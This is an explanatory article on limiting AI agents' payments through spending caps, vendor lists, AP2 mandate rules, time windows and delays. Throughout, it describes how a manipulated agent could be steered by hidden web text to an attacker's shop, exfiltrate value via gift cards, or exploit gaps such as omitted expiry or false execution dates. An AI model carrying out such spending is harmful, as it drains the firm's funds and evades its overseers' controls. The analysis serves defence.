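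Stripe lets a firm cap combined spending across several agents' cards by setting a limit on the cardholder, the person or business to whom Stripe issues the cards. The limit covers only cards registered under that cardholder, so it excludes money held elsewhere, such as in a stablecoin wallet. A card's own limits also carry over to its replacements, so replacing a lost or compromised card doesn't give the agent a new allowance.

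The problem grows when agents can create other agents. In Wang's system, a person has to approve each new sub-agent, and its limits come out of the parent agent's remaining budget. The system also deducts every payment by a sub-agent from the parent's budget. If the office agent has $500 and passes $200 to an agent that books travel, the two still can't spend more than $500 in total.

Payments company Dakota limits an agent's spending both per payee and overall, and each payment must fit within both limits. Dakota recommends in its documentation that software check the remaining allowance before scheduling a payment. Otherwise, the system may accept a scheduled payment but refuse it on its due date several days later, leaving the supplier unpaid without warning.

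An agent that spends in several currencies needs either one cap, with every amount converted to the same currency, or a separate cap for each currency. Stripe converts a foreign amount into the card's currency before it applies a spending limit. The exchange rate may change before settlement, so a purchase that counted as $199 against a $200 cap might end up costing $202.

Wang's system avoids conversion by giving each asset its own limit, but no single limit covers the agent's total spending. The same stablecoin on two blockchains counts as two assets, so an agent with a daily limit of $500 on each can spend $1,000 a day. If the principal has set no limit for an asset, the system asks a person to approve payments in it. Without that rule, an agent could escape its caps by paying in an asset the principal had forgotten to list.

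### When the cost changes after approval

A final charge above the approved amount can also push the day's total over its cap. Suppose the agent has spent $320 and orders a $170 lunch. The order is approved because the total of $490 is under the cap. The caterer then adds a $30 tip, which brings the total to $520 and puts it over the cap. Stripe's documentation warns that later tips and fees can cause spending to exceed a limit.

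The software can't undo the approval, but it should replace the $170 reservation in its records with the final $200, so that it tests the next payment against the true total. If it keeps the original figure, each tip or fee leaves the recorded total further below what the firm has spent. A firm that can't go over $500 at all needs a lower cap to leave room for extras. If final charges might be up to 20% higher than the approved amounts, a cap of $416 keeps the total under $500.

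Spending is harder to control when a service bills after use. For example, a data service might let the agent run searches all day and send the bill at midnight. If the bill is $900, the payment cap will block it, but the firm has already used $900 of searches and may still owe the money. The limit needs to apply to the searches themselves. The firm could pay in advance, for instance, or use the x402 option in which the buyer signs for a maximum charge before the service begins.

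Refunds reduce the agent's total spending, but there is no obvious right way to count them. Suppose the agent has a fixed daily cap of $500, buys the $140 toner on Tuesday and returns it on Wednesday. If the software subtracts the refund from Wednesday's total, the agent can spend $640 that day. Subtracting it from Tuesday's total is harmless but doesn't let the agent spend any more, because Tuesday is over.

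For a lifetime cap, ignoring refunds is more cautious than subtracting them from the agent's total spending. If refunds were subtracted, an agent stuck in a loop of buying and returning goods for a full refund would never reach the cap. Ignoring them may seem unfair, since the firm has its money back, but the manager can always grant more money if the agent runs out.

### Dollars or cents

Payment software often stores amounts in the smallest unit of a currency, so $200 becomes 20,000 cents. Stripe's spending limits use this format. A developer who types 200 instead of 20000 gives the agent a limit of $2, and the first refused purchase will probably reveal the mistake. If a system expects dollars and the developer enters 20000, the agent gets a $20,000 limit. This error is more dangerous because ordinary purchases still work, and nothing alerts the firm until the agent spends too much.

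As of late August 2026, Google's documentation for AP2 still mixes dollars and cents. The rule for the largest and smallest permitted payment requires whole numbers of cents, but the example printed with it gives a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollars. Software that follows the rule should reject 100.50 because it isn't a whole number. Software that drops the decimals would read it as 100 cents and set a limit of $1. Elsewhere, a full example correctly uses 20000 as the maximum for a $199 purchase.

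AP2's rule for a total budget is less clear. It accepts any number, gives 1000.00 as an example and doesn't state a unit. The payments counted towards the budget are in cents, so a provider that compares the numbers directly would refuse a $199 purchase under a $1,000 budget, because 19,900 is more than 1,000. If a firm enters its $1,000 budget in cents, as 100000, and the provider reads that as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000.

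The budget rule also specifies a currency but doesn't require the provider to compare it with the payment's currency. The rule for individual payments does require the currencies to match, so a firm that uses both rules has some protection.

### Budgets and repeat payments in AP2

The budget is one of two AP2 limits that depend on earlier payments. A new payment passes if it and all earlier payments under the same open mandate total no more than the maximum. Suppose the manager signs a mandate with a $1,000 budget and the agent makes three payments of $300. A fourth payment of $100 would pass, but one of $150 would bring the total to $1,050 and fail.

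The other limit, called agent recurrence, lets the agent use an open mandate more than once. It sets how often the agent may pay: on demand, daily, weekly, every two weeks, monthly, quarterly or annually. It can also set a maximum number of payments.

An AP2 mandate's budget never resets, so it caps total spending over the mandate's lifetime. None of AP2's standard limits directly allows several purchases a day up to a total of $500. If the manager combines daily recurrence with a $500 maximum for each payment, the agent can pay only once a day. The manager could sign a new $500 mandate every morning, or a developer could define a new type of limit, which shops and wallets would then have to support.

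Two companies could follow the recurrence rule in good faith and reach different answers about the same payment. The rule requires payments to be "sufficiently separated in time" but doesn't specify whether a month means 30 days or the same date in the next month. It also requires the maximum number of payments to be at least equal to the "current occurrences". If the maximum is 12, a provider that counts only past payments will allow a thirteenth, while one that includes the new payment in the count will stop at 12.

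Under AP2, the credential provider and any participating card network both check the payment mandate. To check a budget, each needs its own running total of earlier payments or access to a shared one. The budget rule doesn't require them to share. If a mandate permits cards from two different wallets, each wallet might count only its own payments, and the agent could spend $2,000 on a $1,000 budget.

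The order of the steps also allows the race condition. The provider checks the payment against the budget and, after approval, adds the amount to the total. AP2 doesn't require the provider to do both in one step or to reserve the money. Unless the provider reserves it anyway, two payments that arrive together could both pass, even if together they put the total over budget.

This is partly why AP2 relies on the agent's own software to prevent double spending. If a manipulated agent uses one mandate to order the same cartridge from two shops, neither shop has reason to know about the other order. The agent's software handles both orders, so it is the natural place to prevent the second signature. A provider that records and reserves every payment under a mandate could also refuse the second payment, but AP2 leaves that optional.

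The double-spending rule also fits poorly with repeat payments, because it lets the agent reuse a mandate only after a rejection. For a monthly subscription, the agent needs to reuse the mandate in March after the February payment has succeeded. Developers presumably treat the recurrence rule as an exception, but the specification doesn't include this exception.

At least one company that checks AP2 mandates, Farigate, does not yet keep a running total of what an agent has spent. Farigate sells software that approves or refuses agents' actions. It records budget and recurrence limits as evidence, but its documentation says enforcement across several payments is planned for a later phase. If an agent has already spent $900 of a $1,000 budget, Farigate's check won't stop another $300 payment for exceeding the budget. The wallet or card network might still refuse the payment if either has kept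 a running total.

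## Approved-vendor lists

A spending cap applies equally to $140 paid to the office-supplies shop and $140 paid to a thief. With an approved-vendor list, the software refuses any payee that isn't listed. It can identify a payee only by comparing data in the payment with data on the list, so the list works only if that data reliably points to the vendor the office manager had in mind.

### What an entry identifies

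| Entry | Who assigns it | Who can change it | What the software compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading name | The vendor chooses it | The vendor | The name in the payment request or card record |
| Web domain | A registrar, to whoever registers it | The holder, who can sell it or let it lapse | The address of the checkout page |
| Merchant number | The vendor's bank or card processor | The bank or processor | The number in the card authorisation request |
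| Category code | The vendor's bank or card processor, from a standard list | The bank or processor | The code in the card authorisation request |
| Bank account | The vendor's bank | The vendor, by opening another account | The account number and bank code in the transfer |
| Blockchain address | Nobody; software derives it from the owner's key | Nobody, though anyone with the key controls it | The full address |

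Trading names are a weak way to identify approved vendors. A shop called Acme Office Supplies may appear in a card record as "ACME OFF SUP 0412", and another business can choose a very similar name. Software that requires an exact match may refuse the real shop, while software that accepts close matches may also accept an impostor.

Identifying a vendor by its domain is more precise, but it only helps where the principal's software can detect which page the agent is paying on. The card issuer usually can't do this. The software also has to compare the whole domain, since anyone can register a longer one that contains the shop's name.

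Merchant numbers suit cards better, because the number reaches the issuer through the card system and the agent can't alter it. But a shop gets a new number when it switches payment processors, and the agent's next order then fails for no obvious reason. A chain may also have many numbers.

An approved-vendor list can match a bank account or a blockchain address exactly, but the payer knows much less about who is behind an address. Gong notes that a counterparty in traditional finance has to pass identity and money-laundering checks, whereas a program can control a blockchain address without any. If a payment goes to the wrong bank account, the bank at least has a record of who opened the account.

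### What a list adds to a cap

Take the same weekend attack on the office agent, with the $500 daily cap that resets at midnight. This time the attacker also runs an online shop and wants the agent to buy from it. The most the agent can spend depends on which rules the manager has set:

| Rules | At the attacker's shop | At the three approved vendors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
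| List only | $0 | No limit | No limit |
| Cap and list | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The list stops the attacker from collecting the money directly, which removes the motive for many attacks. It doesn't reduce the total the firm can lose under the cap, so an attacker who only wants to harm the firm can still make the agent waste $2,000 on catering.

An attacker can also profit without being the payee. For example, the attacker could get the agent to order tablets from the approved computer dealer and have them sent to the attacker's address. The card issuer would see a payment to a listed vendor but usually no delivery details. The manager can prevent this by asking the dealer to deliver only to the office, but then the agent can't send equipment to someone who works from home.

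The APort Vault tests suggest that software can enforce an approved-vendor list reliably. Most of the failures below occur even when the list is enforced, because the problem is in the list entry itself.

### Merchants and payees in AP2

A user of AP2 can sign two vendor lists. The allowed-merchants list belongs to the checkout mandate, and the merchant checks it. The allowed-payees list belongs to the payment mandate, and the credential provider and any participating card network check it. Each entry has an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website.

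The agent shows each merchant only that merchant's entry on the allowed-merchants list. Hashes hide the other entries, so an office-supplies shop doesn't learn which computer dealer the firm uses. If the agent reveals no entry, or only another merchant's entry, the merchant must reject the order.

This works well when a manipulated or confused agent visits an honest shop, but it fails when the shop is dishonest. Suppose text hidden on a web page sends the agent to BargainToner, an unlisted shop that belongs to the person who planted the text. If the manager signed only an allowed-merchants list, BargainToner is the only company that has to check whether it is on the list, and it can ignore the result and accept the order. The manager's wallet provider receives a payment mandate with no limit on payees, finds that the amount is acceptable and releases a payment token.

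An allowed-payees list adds a check by the wallet provider, which BargainToner doesn't control. The payment mandate names BargainToner as the payee, the wallet provider doesn't find it on the list, and the payment fails. A manager who wants a vendor list in AP2 should therefore put it in both mandates.

Even then, the wallet provider relies on the payee name that the agent's software enters in the mandate. A manipulated agent could name the office-supplies shop while placing the order with BargainToner. The wallet provider would approve the payment because it normally sees only a hash of the checkout, which doesn't show the seller. BargainToner's payment processor must confirm that the token belongs to this checkout, which it does, but AP2 doesn't explicitly require the processor to compare the named payee with the shop collecting the money.

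A token that only the named seller can use would prevent this, and Stripe already creates tokens for particular sellers. The agent's software could also compare the names in the shop's signed checkout and the payment mandate before signing, since it holds both. That comparison has to run in ordinary code that the model can't influence, and the manager has to trust that the developer wrote it.

AP2's documentation lists manipulated agents, stolen tokens and reused mandates as threats, but not a merchant that skips its own check. The specification also allows BargainToner to act as payment processor and credential provider, in which case it would be checking itself at every step. The signed mandates would still help the manager afterwards by showing that BargainToner was never on the list.

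The specification also leaves it somewhat unclear what counts as a match, because neither rule says which fields have to agree. The format requires a "unique" merchant identifier, but the specification doesn't say who assigns it, and the short examples printed with both rules leave it out. One wallet provider might compare identifiers while another compares names, and a provider that compared only names could accept an impostor with the same name as a listed shop.

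### When a vendor's bank details change

Suppose the office-supplies shop sends invoices and the agent pays them by bank transfer. A fraudster gets into the shop's email account and sends a $140 invoice with a note saying the shop has changed banks. If the list contains only the shop's name, the payment goes through, because the name matches and the amount is under the cap. The software refuses the payment if the list contains the shop's account number.

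The FBI calls frauds of this kind business email compromise, and people have been falling for them for years. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Total losses were 10% higher than in 2024. The category also includes frauds that don't involve a vendor, such as emails that imitate a company's chief executive, so it isn't clear how much of the money went to changed vendor accounts.

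An agent that reads the firm's email will receive the same false invoices. The $200 payment cap would keep each loss small, but a firm that pays large suppliers by invoice can't use a cap that low.

Two linked cases in the FBI report show how this works. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri received wire instructions for more than $1.3 million from what looked like the title company, and the money went to a fraudulent account. Someone had told the account's owner, also a scam victim, to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, which had already frozen the account, asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions. The instructions were false, and the city's bank recalled the money.

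The simplest remedy is to treat new bank details as a new vendor. The agent can report that the shop has asked for a change, but only a person can edit the list. That person first calls the shop on a number the firm already had, because the fraudster may have put a false number in the email. Each call takes a few minutes, and the real shop may wait longer for its money if nobody is available. Some firms also wait before making the first payment to a new account.

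A bank can help by checking the account name. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the receiving bank replies that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. British banks call this Confirmation of Payee, and EU rules require banks in the euro area to offer a similar check. In the Missouri case, this check would probably have shown that the account didn't belong to the title company.

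Name checks also produce false alarms. Acme Office Supplies may have an account under the name of its parent company or founder. If the agent's software refuses everything except an exact match, a person will have to sort out many legitimate payments. If the language model decides which mismatches to accept, a fraudster can supply an excuse, such as "our parent company now handles payments". Code should make the decision, using the account name the firm saved when it first approved the vendor. If the software takes the name from the new invoice instead, the fraudster can write the fraudulent account's real name there, and the check will report a match.

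A fraudster may also open an account in a name close to the vendor's, which a name check won't catch but a phone call might.

If a payment goes to the wrong account, the firm has to act quickly. In 2025 the FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. That rate may not apply to a typical victim, because it includes other kinds of fraud and covers only the incidents the team took up. In one case from August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to an impostor, and the full amount was still in the account when the bank put a hold on it. If an agent pays an invoice on Friday night, a fraudster may have the whole weekend to move the money before anyone at the firm checks the payment.

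### Lookalike blockchain addresses

An Ethereum address is "0x" followed by 40 characters. Wallets usually show only the beginning and end, and people tend to copy addresses from their past transactions. In address poisoning, an attacker creates an address that begins and ends like one the victim has paid, then makes it appear in the victim's transaction history so that the victim will later copy it by mistake.

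*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes several losses, the largest of which was about $70 million. In May 2024 someone sent 0.05 ether to the intended recipient, possibly as a test. Within minutes, a lookalike address appeared in the sender's history with an entry for 0.05 of a fake token. It shared the first four and last six characters of the real address. About an hour later the sender transferred the $70 million to the lookalike. The first payment didn't protect the sender because the large one went to a different address.

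Each of the 40 characters has 16 possible values, so an attacker has to generate about 1.1 trillion (16¹⁰) addresses on average to match ten of them. Computers can do this. In *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (2025), Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues identify a large group of attackers who appear to use graphics processors for the search. Matching all 40 characters would take about 16⁴⁰ attempts, a 49-digit number far beyond any computer. Software that compares the whole address will therefore catch every lookalike.

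Tsuchiya and colleagues found 270 million attempts against 17 million victims over two years on the Ethereum and BSC blockchains. At least 6,633 succeeded, or roughly one in 41,000, causing losses of at least $83.8 million. Each attempt costs so little that the attacks can be worthwhile even at that rate.

Dau and colleagues studied only Ethereum, from November 2022 to May 2025, and found 4,209 mistaken transfers worth about $166 million. One $70 million transfer made up 42% of that. The two studies cover different blockchains and dates, so the higher total is not evidence that losses doubled. Blockchain records don't show whether a person or a program chose the address, so neither total measures how often software makes this mistake.

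A program that compares full addresses can still approve an attacker's address if it builds its list from every address the firm has paid according to the transaction history. An attacker can make that history show a payment the firm never made. As *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains, a transfer of zero tokens changes nobody's balance but still creates a record. On Ethereum, anyone can create such a record from the firm's address to their own without the firm's key.

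Poisoning transfers usually appear to run from the target to the attacker. Dau and colleagues found 14.8 million poisoning transfers in genuine tokens. Of these, 80.3% appeared to run in that direction, and all of those had a value of zero. Attackers also made 37.7 million transfers in fake tokens with names like those of real ones. Nearly all of these appeared to run in the same direction, and because the attacker controls the fake token, the record can show any amount. A program that automatically approved past payees could add thousands of attackers to the firm's list.

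The manager should get each payment address directly from the vendor, confirm it through another channel and save it in full. The agent should then choose the vendor by name from the saved list, and ordinary code should fill in the address. If the manager sends a test payment first, the large payment should use the same saved entry.

Listing vendors by address takes little work for a regular supplier with one address. It is much less convenient for vendors that create a new address for every order, because each order would need a new entry. The manager could instead approve a payment company that passes the money on to such vendors, but then the list would no longer show which vendor receives it.

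### Marketplaces and gift cards

The same thing happens with online marketplaces. Suppose the approved computer dealer also lets other companies sell through its website. The dealer collects the card payment and passes the money to the seller. The card issuer sees the dealer's name and merchant number whether the agent buys from the dealer or from one of thousands of sellers the manager has never heard of.

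An attacker can therefore open a seller account on the marketplace, offer a $20 cable for $199 and plant text that leads the agent to buy it. The list and the $200 cap both allow the payment, and the attacker receives most of the money after the marketplace takes its commission. The list no longer keeps attackers from becoming payees, which was its main advantage.

The manager could remove the marketplace from the list, but the firm might pay more or lose access to items sold nowhere else. If the marketplace offers business accounts that restrict purchases to certain sellers, the manager can use that setting instead. The marketplace has to enforce it, because the card issuer doesn't know who the seller is. AP2's merchant entries also lack a separate field for a seller within a marketplace, though developers could define a new kind of limit for this.

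Gift cards let an agent get around the list even when every approved vendor is honest. If the office-supplies shop sells them, a manipulated agent can buy a $200 gift card and email the code to an attacker. The list allows the purchase because the shop is approved, and neither the policy check nor the card issuer examines the email because it isn't a payment. With a $500 daily cap, the agent could give away $500 in gift cards every day.

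The card issuer can rarely stop an agent from buying the wrong items at an approved shop without seeing the cart, but the shop can. The manager can ask the shop to block gift cards on the firm's account, or use an AP2 checkout mandate that lists the acceptable items. Relying on the shop to check purchases isn't much of a problem here, because the shop is honest and the agent is the one that can't be trusted. However, someone has to keep the list of items up to date. If the manufacturer replaces an approved toner cartridge with a new model, the agent can't buy the new one until someone adds it.

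If a shop offers no way to block gift card purchases, the manager has to either remove it from the list or accept that the firm could lose up to a day's spending cap through gift cards. If the shop supplies most of what the office needs, lowering the cap is probably more practical than removing the shop.

### Category codes

A principal can also approve a type of business. Each merchant that accepts cards has a four-digit code for its main line of trade, and the card issuer can check this code against a list of permitted types. This is useful when nobody can name the vendors in advance, such as when an agent that books business trips may need to pay a hotel in a town where nobody from the firm has stayed.

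A merchant category code covers far more businesses than most principals need. If an office manager approves the code for caterers instead of one specific caterer, the agent can pay any caterer that accepts cards. An attacker who manages to register as a caterer becomes an approved payee wherever that rule is used.

A merchant category code describes the seller rather than the purchase. A supermarket has a code for groceries even though it may also sell phones, alcohol and gift cards, so a principal who allows "groceries" allows all of those too. The code can also block a purchase the principal meant to allow. If a firm allows only caterers, the issuer will refuse its lunch order from a caterer that began as a restaurant and whose processor never changed the code.

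For a few regular vendors, merchant numbers work better than category codes. The manager can still use category codes to block types of business the agent should never pay, such as casinos and money-transfer services. A wrong code then lets through an occasional bad payment but doesn't stop ordinary purchases. When the agent needs a whole category, such as hotels, a separate low cap for that category limits how much it can misspend, but may also prevent it from booking a room in an expensive city.

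### Entries that are too broad or out of date

Any kind of entry on an approved-vendor list can cover too much. A manager who approves a large company for printer paper might also be letting the agent buy the company's cloud computing, on which a faulty agent can spend money very quickly. A domain entry can also be too broad, because some shop-hosting services give each customer a web address that ends in the service's own domain, such as `toner.shophost.example`. A rule that accepts every address ending in `shophost.example` approves every shop on the service. To approve only one shop, the rule has to match that shop's full address.

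An entry can also become wrong without anyone editing it. For example, the caterer might close and let its domain registration lapse, and somebody else might register the domain. Or the firm might end its contract with the computer dealer but leave the dealer on the list, so the agent keeps ordering from it. The software can't detect an old entry unless the list includes dates.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format for agents' rules that records when the policy starts and ends and when someone last reviewed it. Every exception must name the person who approved it, give a reason and expire after a stated time. A firm could use this to approve a caterer for a single event without leaving it on the list for years. Another system has to enforce the rules, though, and whoever renews an entry still has to check it.

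If each review takes five minutes, a company with 200 vendors would spend almost 17 hours every quarter reviewing them, and the reviewer might start approving entries without looking. The company could save time by automatically suspending vendors it hasn't used for 90 days, but this would also suspend a vendor it pays once a year, and the agent couldn't pay the annual bill when it arrived.

### New vendors and missed purchases

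A list that works as intended still costs the firm money. Suppose a new shop sells the $140 cartridge for $110. The agent can find the offer but can't accept it, so the firm pays $30 more per cartridge until someone approves the shop. If all three approved vendors run out of toner, the agent can't buy any. An approved vendor may also have less reason to offer good prices if it knows the agent can't easily buy elsewhere.

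The cost of checking vendors is hardest to justify for very small payments. An agent doing research might want data from dozens of services it has never used, at $0.001 a request. If a manager who earns $30 an hour takes five minutes to check each service, one check costs $2.50, as much as 2,500 requests. It may be cheaper to do without a list and give the agent a separate wallet with a few dollars in it, so that a bad service can take no more than that.

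A softer rule has the agent ask a person about unlisted vendors instead of refusing them. Mavračić's format has "require escalation" as a third result, alongside "allow" and "deny". AP2 has a similar option of asking the user when a company can't check a limit. In the toner example, the manager would see the $110 offer and could accept it. But the agent has to wait for the answer, and if it asks about every new shop, the manager is back to approving purchases one at a time.

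Approved-vendor lists also put new vendors at a disadvantage. A shop that isn't on any list can't win its first order from an agent by offering a lower price, because it first has to persuade a person to add it. If agent providers supply ready-made lists, they will probably start with large, familiar companies, and many customers may never change the defaults.

Small shops may also struggle with the technology. AP2's designers argue that without a common standard, merchants would have to support many different payment systems, which would be especially hard for small and medium-sized businesses. A common standard would reduce that burden, but a shop that uses AP2 still needs an online catalogue and signed checkouts, and it or a technology company it pays has to verify the mandates. A caterer that takes orders by phone would have to change more, even if it has supplied the office for years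 and the manager trusts it.

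## Operating hours, expiry dates and delays

A spending cap and an approved-vendor list treat a $140 toner order the same way at 10:15 on a Tuesday and at 03:00 on a Sunday. Three other rules take account of time. People often confuse them, but they have different effects on the same order. Suppose the office agent tries to buy toner at 20:00 on a Friday in June:

| Rule | Example setting | What happens to the order |
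|---|---|---|
| Operating hours | 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday | The software refuses it, but the agent can try again on Monday |
| Validity window | 1 to 30 June | It goes through, but the same order in July would fail, and so would every later one |
| Delay | 24 hours | The software accepts it but holds the money until 20:00 on Saturday |

Operating hours limit payments to times when someone is likely to notice a bad one. An expiry date ends permissions that people have forgotten about. A delay gives someone a chance to cancel a payment before the money leaves.

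### What operating hours prevent

In the weekend attack, the firm could have lost $2,000 under the $500 daily cap before anyone noticed at 06:00 on Monday. Operating hours would have prevented the whole loss and given the firm three hours to stop the agent before it could pay again.

The result is worse if nobody notices and the attacker waits. At 09:00 on Monday the agent can make two payments of $200 and one of $100, which uses up the day's $500 within seconds. Wang acknowledges this weakness in the AESP payment system. An attacker who knows the operating hours can line up payments for the moment they begin. The budget limits the total, but the money may be gone before a person can react. An attacker who takes over during operating hours, such as at 11:00 on a Wednesday, can spend immediately.

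Operating hours cut the agent's working time by much more than they cut the maximum loss. Limiting the agent to office hours reduces its working time from 168 hours a week to 40, or by 76%. But the most it can spend in a week falls by only 29%, from $3,500 to $2,500, because it can spend a whole day's cap in a few minutes. If the firm had no cap on total spending, the hours rule would not limit the loss at all.

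The rule also depends on someone watching during the permitted hours. If the office manager works mornings only, an agent that can pay until 17:00 has four or five unsupervised hours every day. The permitted hours should be those when a person will see an alert and can act on it, which may be fewer than the hours the office is open.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much operating hours reduce losses from AI agents. The APort Vault tests had no operating-hours rule. Wang plans to compare a payment limit alone with a payment limit plus operating hours of 09:00 to 21:00, using 1,000 unauthorised requests and 500 legitimate ones, but has reported no results.

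The planned test would leave the main questions open even once it had results. Wang designed all the legitimate requests to fall within the permitted hours, so the test can't measure how many useful purchases the rule would block. The measured benefit would depend on how many unauthorised requests Wang placed outside those hours, and a real attacker could choose to act within them.

### Urgent purchases outside hours

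If the office router fails on Saturday morning and a customer event starts on Sunday, the agent can find a replacement but can't pay for it until Monday. The delay might cost the firm far more than the router.

Wang's system sends a refused payment to the owner's device, where the owner can approve, reject or change it. The request expires after 30 minutes by default. This works well at 11:00 on a Saturday but badly at 03:00, when the owner is probably asleep. A longer deadline would help with the router, but the owner might then approve a request after the agent had found another solution.

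A firm could also add a second policy that allows weekend payments of up to, say, $50, because Wang's system approves a payment if any one of the agent's active policies permits it. But this also means that a broader policy can bypass the hours rule. If the manager creates a policy with no hours limit for Sunday's event and forgets about it, the agent can use it at any time of night from then on.

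### Validity windows and forgotten permissions

An end date would have removed that temporary policy without anyone having to remember it. An end date can also close an agent's spending permission when a project finishes. Suppose the firm gives an agent a $500 daily cap for a trade fair that takes two working weeks to prepare. The agent can spend at most $5,000 in those ten days. If the permission stays open for a year of 260 weekdays, the maximum rises to $130,000, even with the weekday hours rule.

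Donald Kossmann, the payments executive who warned of "intent drift", sees a similar problem in OAuth, a common way to let one online service act for a person in another. He told Help Net Security that such delegation assumes fairly limited actions that a user starts. An agent may keep acting for months, across many merchants, in ways the user didn't anticipate when giving consent. Kossmann's company has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells services for disputed payments, but the trade-fair example doesn't depend on his judgement.

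A permission that expires too early can interrupt a purchase or leave a bill unpaid, and renewing it takes someone's time. As with vendor reviews, a manager with many permissions to renew may approve them all without checking. It helps to choose an expiry date that fits the task, such as the last day of the trade fair, and to require the manager to create a new permission if the work continues.

An end date limits how long losses can continue, but it does little against fast misuse. An attacker who controls the agent on the first day of a two-week permission has the full two weeks to spend money, and the spending cap limits how quickly the losses grow during that time.

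### Expiry in AP2

Each AP2 mandate can carry an expiry time, after which companies should no longer accept it. AP2 recommends the shortest time that lets the agent finish its task. The open mandates in its examples last one hour, and the agent uses them within 20 seconds.

An hour is long enough to buy a toner cartridge that is in stock. But in another of AP2's examples, the user asks the agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which might take weeks. A subscription with 12 monthly payments needs a mandate that lasts at least 11 months, and the agent could misuse it at any time during those months, within the mandate's other limits. AP2's documentation describes mandates as "long-lived" and advises developers to give users a way to manage active ones.

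AP2 makes the expiry time optional and sets no default, so a manipulated agent could draft a mandate with no expiry or with one ten years away. A wallet app could prevent this by displaying the expiry date prominently and refusing to sign an open mandate without one.

The checkout mandate and the payment mandate can each have their own expiry. As with vendor lists, the manager should set the time limit in both, so that the firm doesn't depend on the seller to enforce it.

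### AP2's execution-date rule

Expiry controls how long the agent can use the mandate. A separate AP2 rule sets the earliest date, the latest date or both for the payment itself. If a caterer's deposit is due in mid-June, the manager can sign a mandate on 1 June that permits payment only from 10 to 15 June. The agent writes an execution date into the closed mandate, and the wallet provider checks that it falls within those limits.

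The agent can also omit the execution date, which AP2 defines as a request for immediate payment. The rule doesn't specify how to check a request without a date. Farigate, whose software checks mandates, uses the date of its own decision, so an undated request made on 1 June would fail. Farigate's documentation describes this as stricter than AP2's own software kit. This implies that the kit skips the check when the date is missing. If a wallet provider did the same, the agent could pay the deposit nine days early by omitting the date.

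A false date creates a similar gap. On 1 June the agent could write 10 June in the mandate. The mandate passes because that date is within the limits and the rule doesn't compare it with the current time. The wallet provider also has to hold the payment until 10 June. If it releases a payment token at once, the shop may be able to charge the card on 1 June.

It is also unclear whether a mandate must still be valid on the execution date. Suppose a mandate expires on Friday, and on Thursday the agent presents it with an execution date of the following Tuesday. The mandate is valid when the provider checks it but will have expired by the execution date. The execution-date rule doesn't cover this case, so one provider might pay on Tuesday and another might refuse.

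AP2 has no standard rule for operating hours, though a developer could define one. The manager could get a similar result by signing a mandate at 09:00 that expires at 17:00, but would have to sign a new one every morning.

Limiting the execution date is another possible way to keep payments within office hours, but it may not work reliably. The limits in AP2's example include times as well as dates, so the manager could sign five mandates on Monday, one for each day's office hours. But AP2 describes the execution date itself only as a date. If the agent writes "2026-06-10" and the provider reads it as midnight, the payment falls outside a window that opens at 09:00.

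### Delays before a payment or a new payee

A delay is most valuable when the payer can't reverse the payment, as with stablecoins. If the firm's software holds a $140 transfer for two hours before sending it, the manager can cancel it for free during that time.

The software has to hold the payment before it signs a transfer or releases card details. Once the shop has asked the card issuer for authorisation, it's too late for a delay, because the issuer has to answer within seconds. Delays don't suit x402 purchases, because the agent is waiting for the data. Firms that buy data this way have to rely on a small balance instead.

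A firm can avoid delaying routine orders by holding only payments above a certain size. With a $100 threshold, a $20 box of pens would go through without delay. But an attacker could avoid the delay by splitting a $500 theft into payments of $99 or less. Applying the threshold to each payee's daily total makes this harder, though an attacker with several payee accounts could still spread the money among them.

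Delaying new payees causes less inconvenience than delaying every payment, because a firm adds each vendor only once. Suppose a fraudster persuades someone at the firm to replace the office-supplies shop's bank details on Monday at 10:00. If new details take effect after 24 hours, the fraudster can't collect anything before Tuesday at 10:00. Someone at the firm can use that time to phone the shop and check the new details, if nobody has done so already.

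A delay helps only if someone receives an alert and can cancel the payment. The working time within the delay also matters more than its total length. A 24-hour delay that starts at 16:55 on Friday ends at 16:55 on Saturday, before anyone is back at work. If the software counted eight working hours instead, the delay would end at 16:55 on Monday, giving the manager almost a full working day to review the payment.

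Waiting can also cost money. The shop may sell out or raise its price, and a supplier may withdraw a discount for prompt payment. The firm also has to reserve the amount throughout the delay, so that an agent can't spend the same money on a later request.

### Payments that leave at another time

Operating hours can apply when the agent requests a payment, when the software releases it or when the seller charges the card. A rule that checks only one of these times can let through payments it should stop or block legitimate ones.

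If the software checks operating hours only when the agent makes a request, the agent can submit a transfer at 16:50 on Friday and schedule it for 02:00 on Saturday. The request is within hours, but the money leaves while the office is empty. The software can prevent this by checking the hours again when it releases the payment.

Stablecoin payments need an extra precaution, because the agent may hold a signed payment and send it later. A signature it obtains at 16:59 could move money at 03:00. An x402 signature contains a validity window, which the policy check should also limit to a few minutes so that the agent can't use the signature hours later.

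Checking the hours at the card issuer creates the opposite problem, because it can block payments the firm wants to make. For example, a design service might charge the firm's card for a subscription at 03:00 on the first of each month. Even if the agent signed up during office hours, the issuer would refuse the charge because it arrives at night, and the firm could lose access to the service. To avoid this, the firm would need an exception for that merchant, or a separate card with no hours rule and a cap just above the subscription price.

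Some systems may hold early requests in a queue instead of refusing them. This creates a rush at opening time, even without an attacker. Suppose the agent tries to order one $140 cartridge at 18:00 on Friday, gets no confirmation and tries again every hour. By 09:00 on Monday the queue contains 63 orders. The software releases three of them, for $420, and the daily cap blocks the fourth. The firm has bought three cartridges instead of one and has only $80 left to spend that day.

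Refusing early requests avoids this, as long as the agent's own software doesn't save them up and send them all at 09:00. If a firm wants a queue, the software should keep one copy of each order and show the list to a person before releasing anything. The software could also cap spending at $100 in the first hour, which would slow both a faulty agent and an attacker who has waited all weekend.

### Clocks, time zones and holidays

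Software that enforces a time rule shouldn't accept the time from the agent, since a manipulated agent could claim at midnight that it was noon. The clock on the agent's computer is little better if the agent can change the computer's settings. A card issuer or wallet provider can use its own clock, which the agent can't change.

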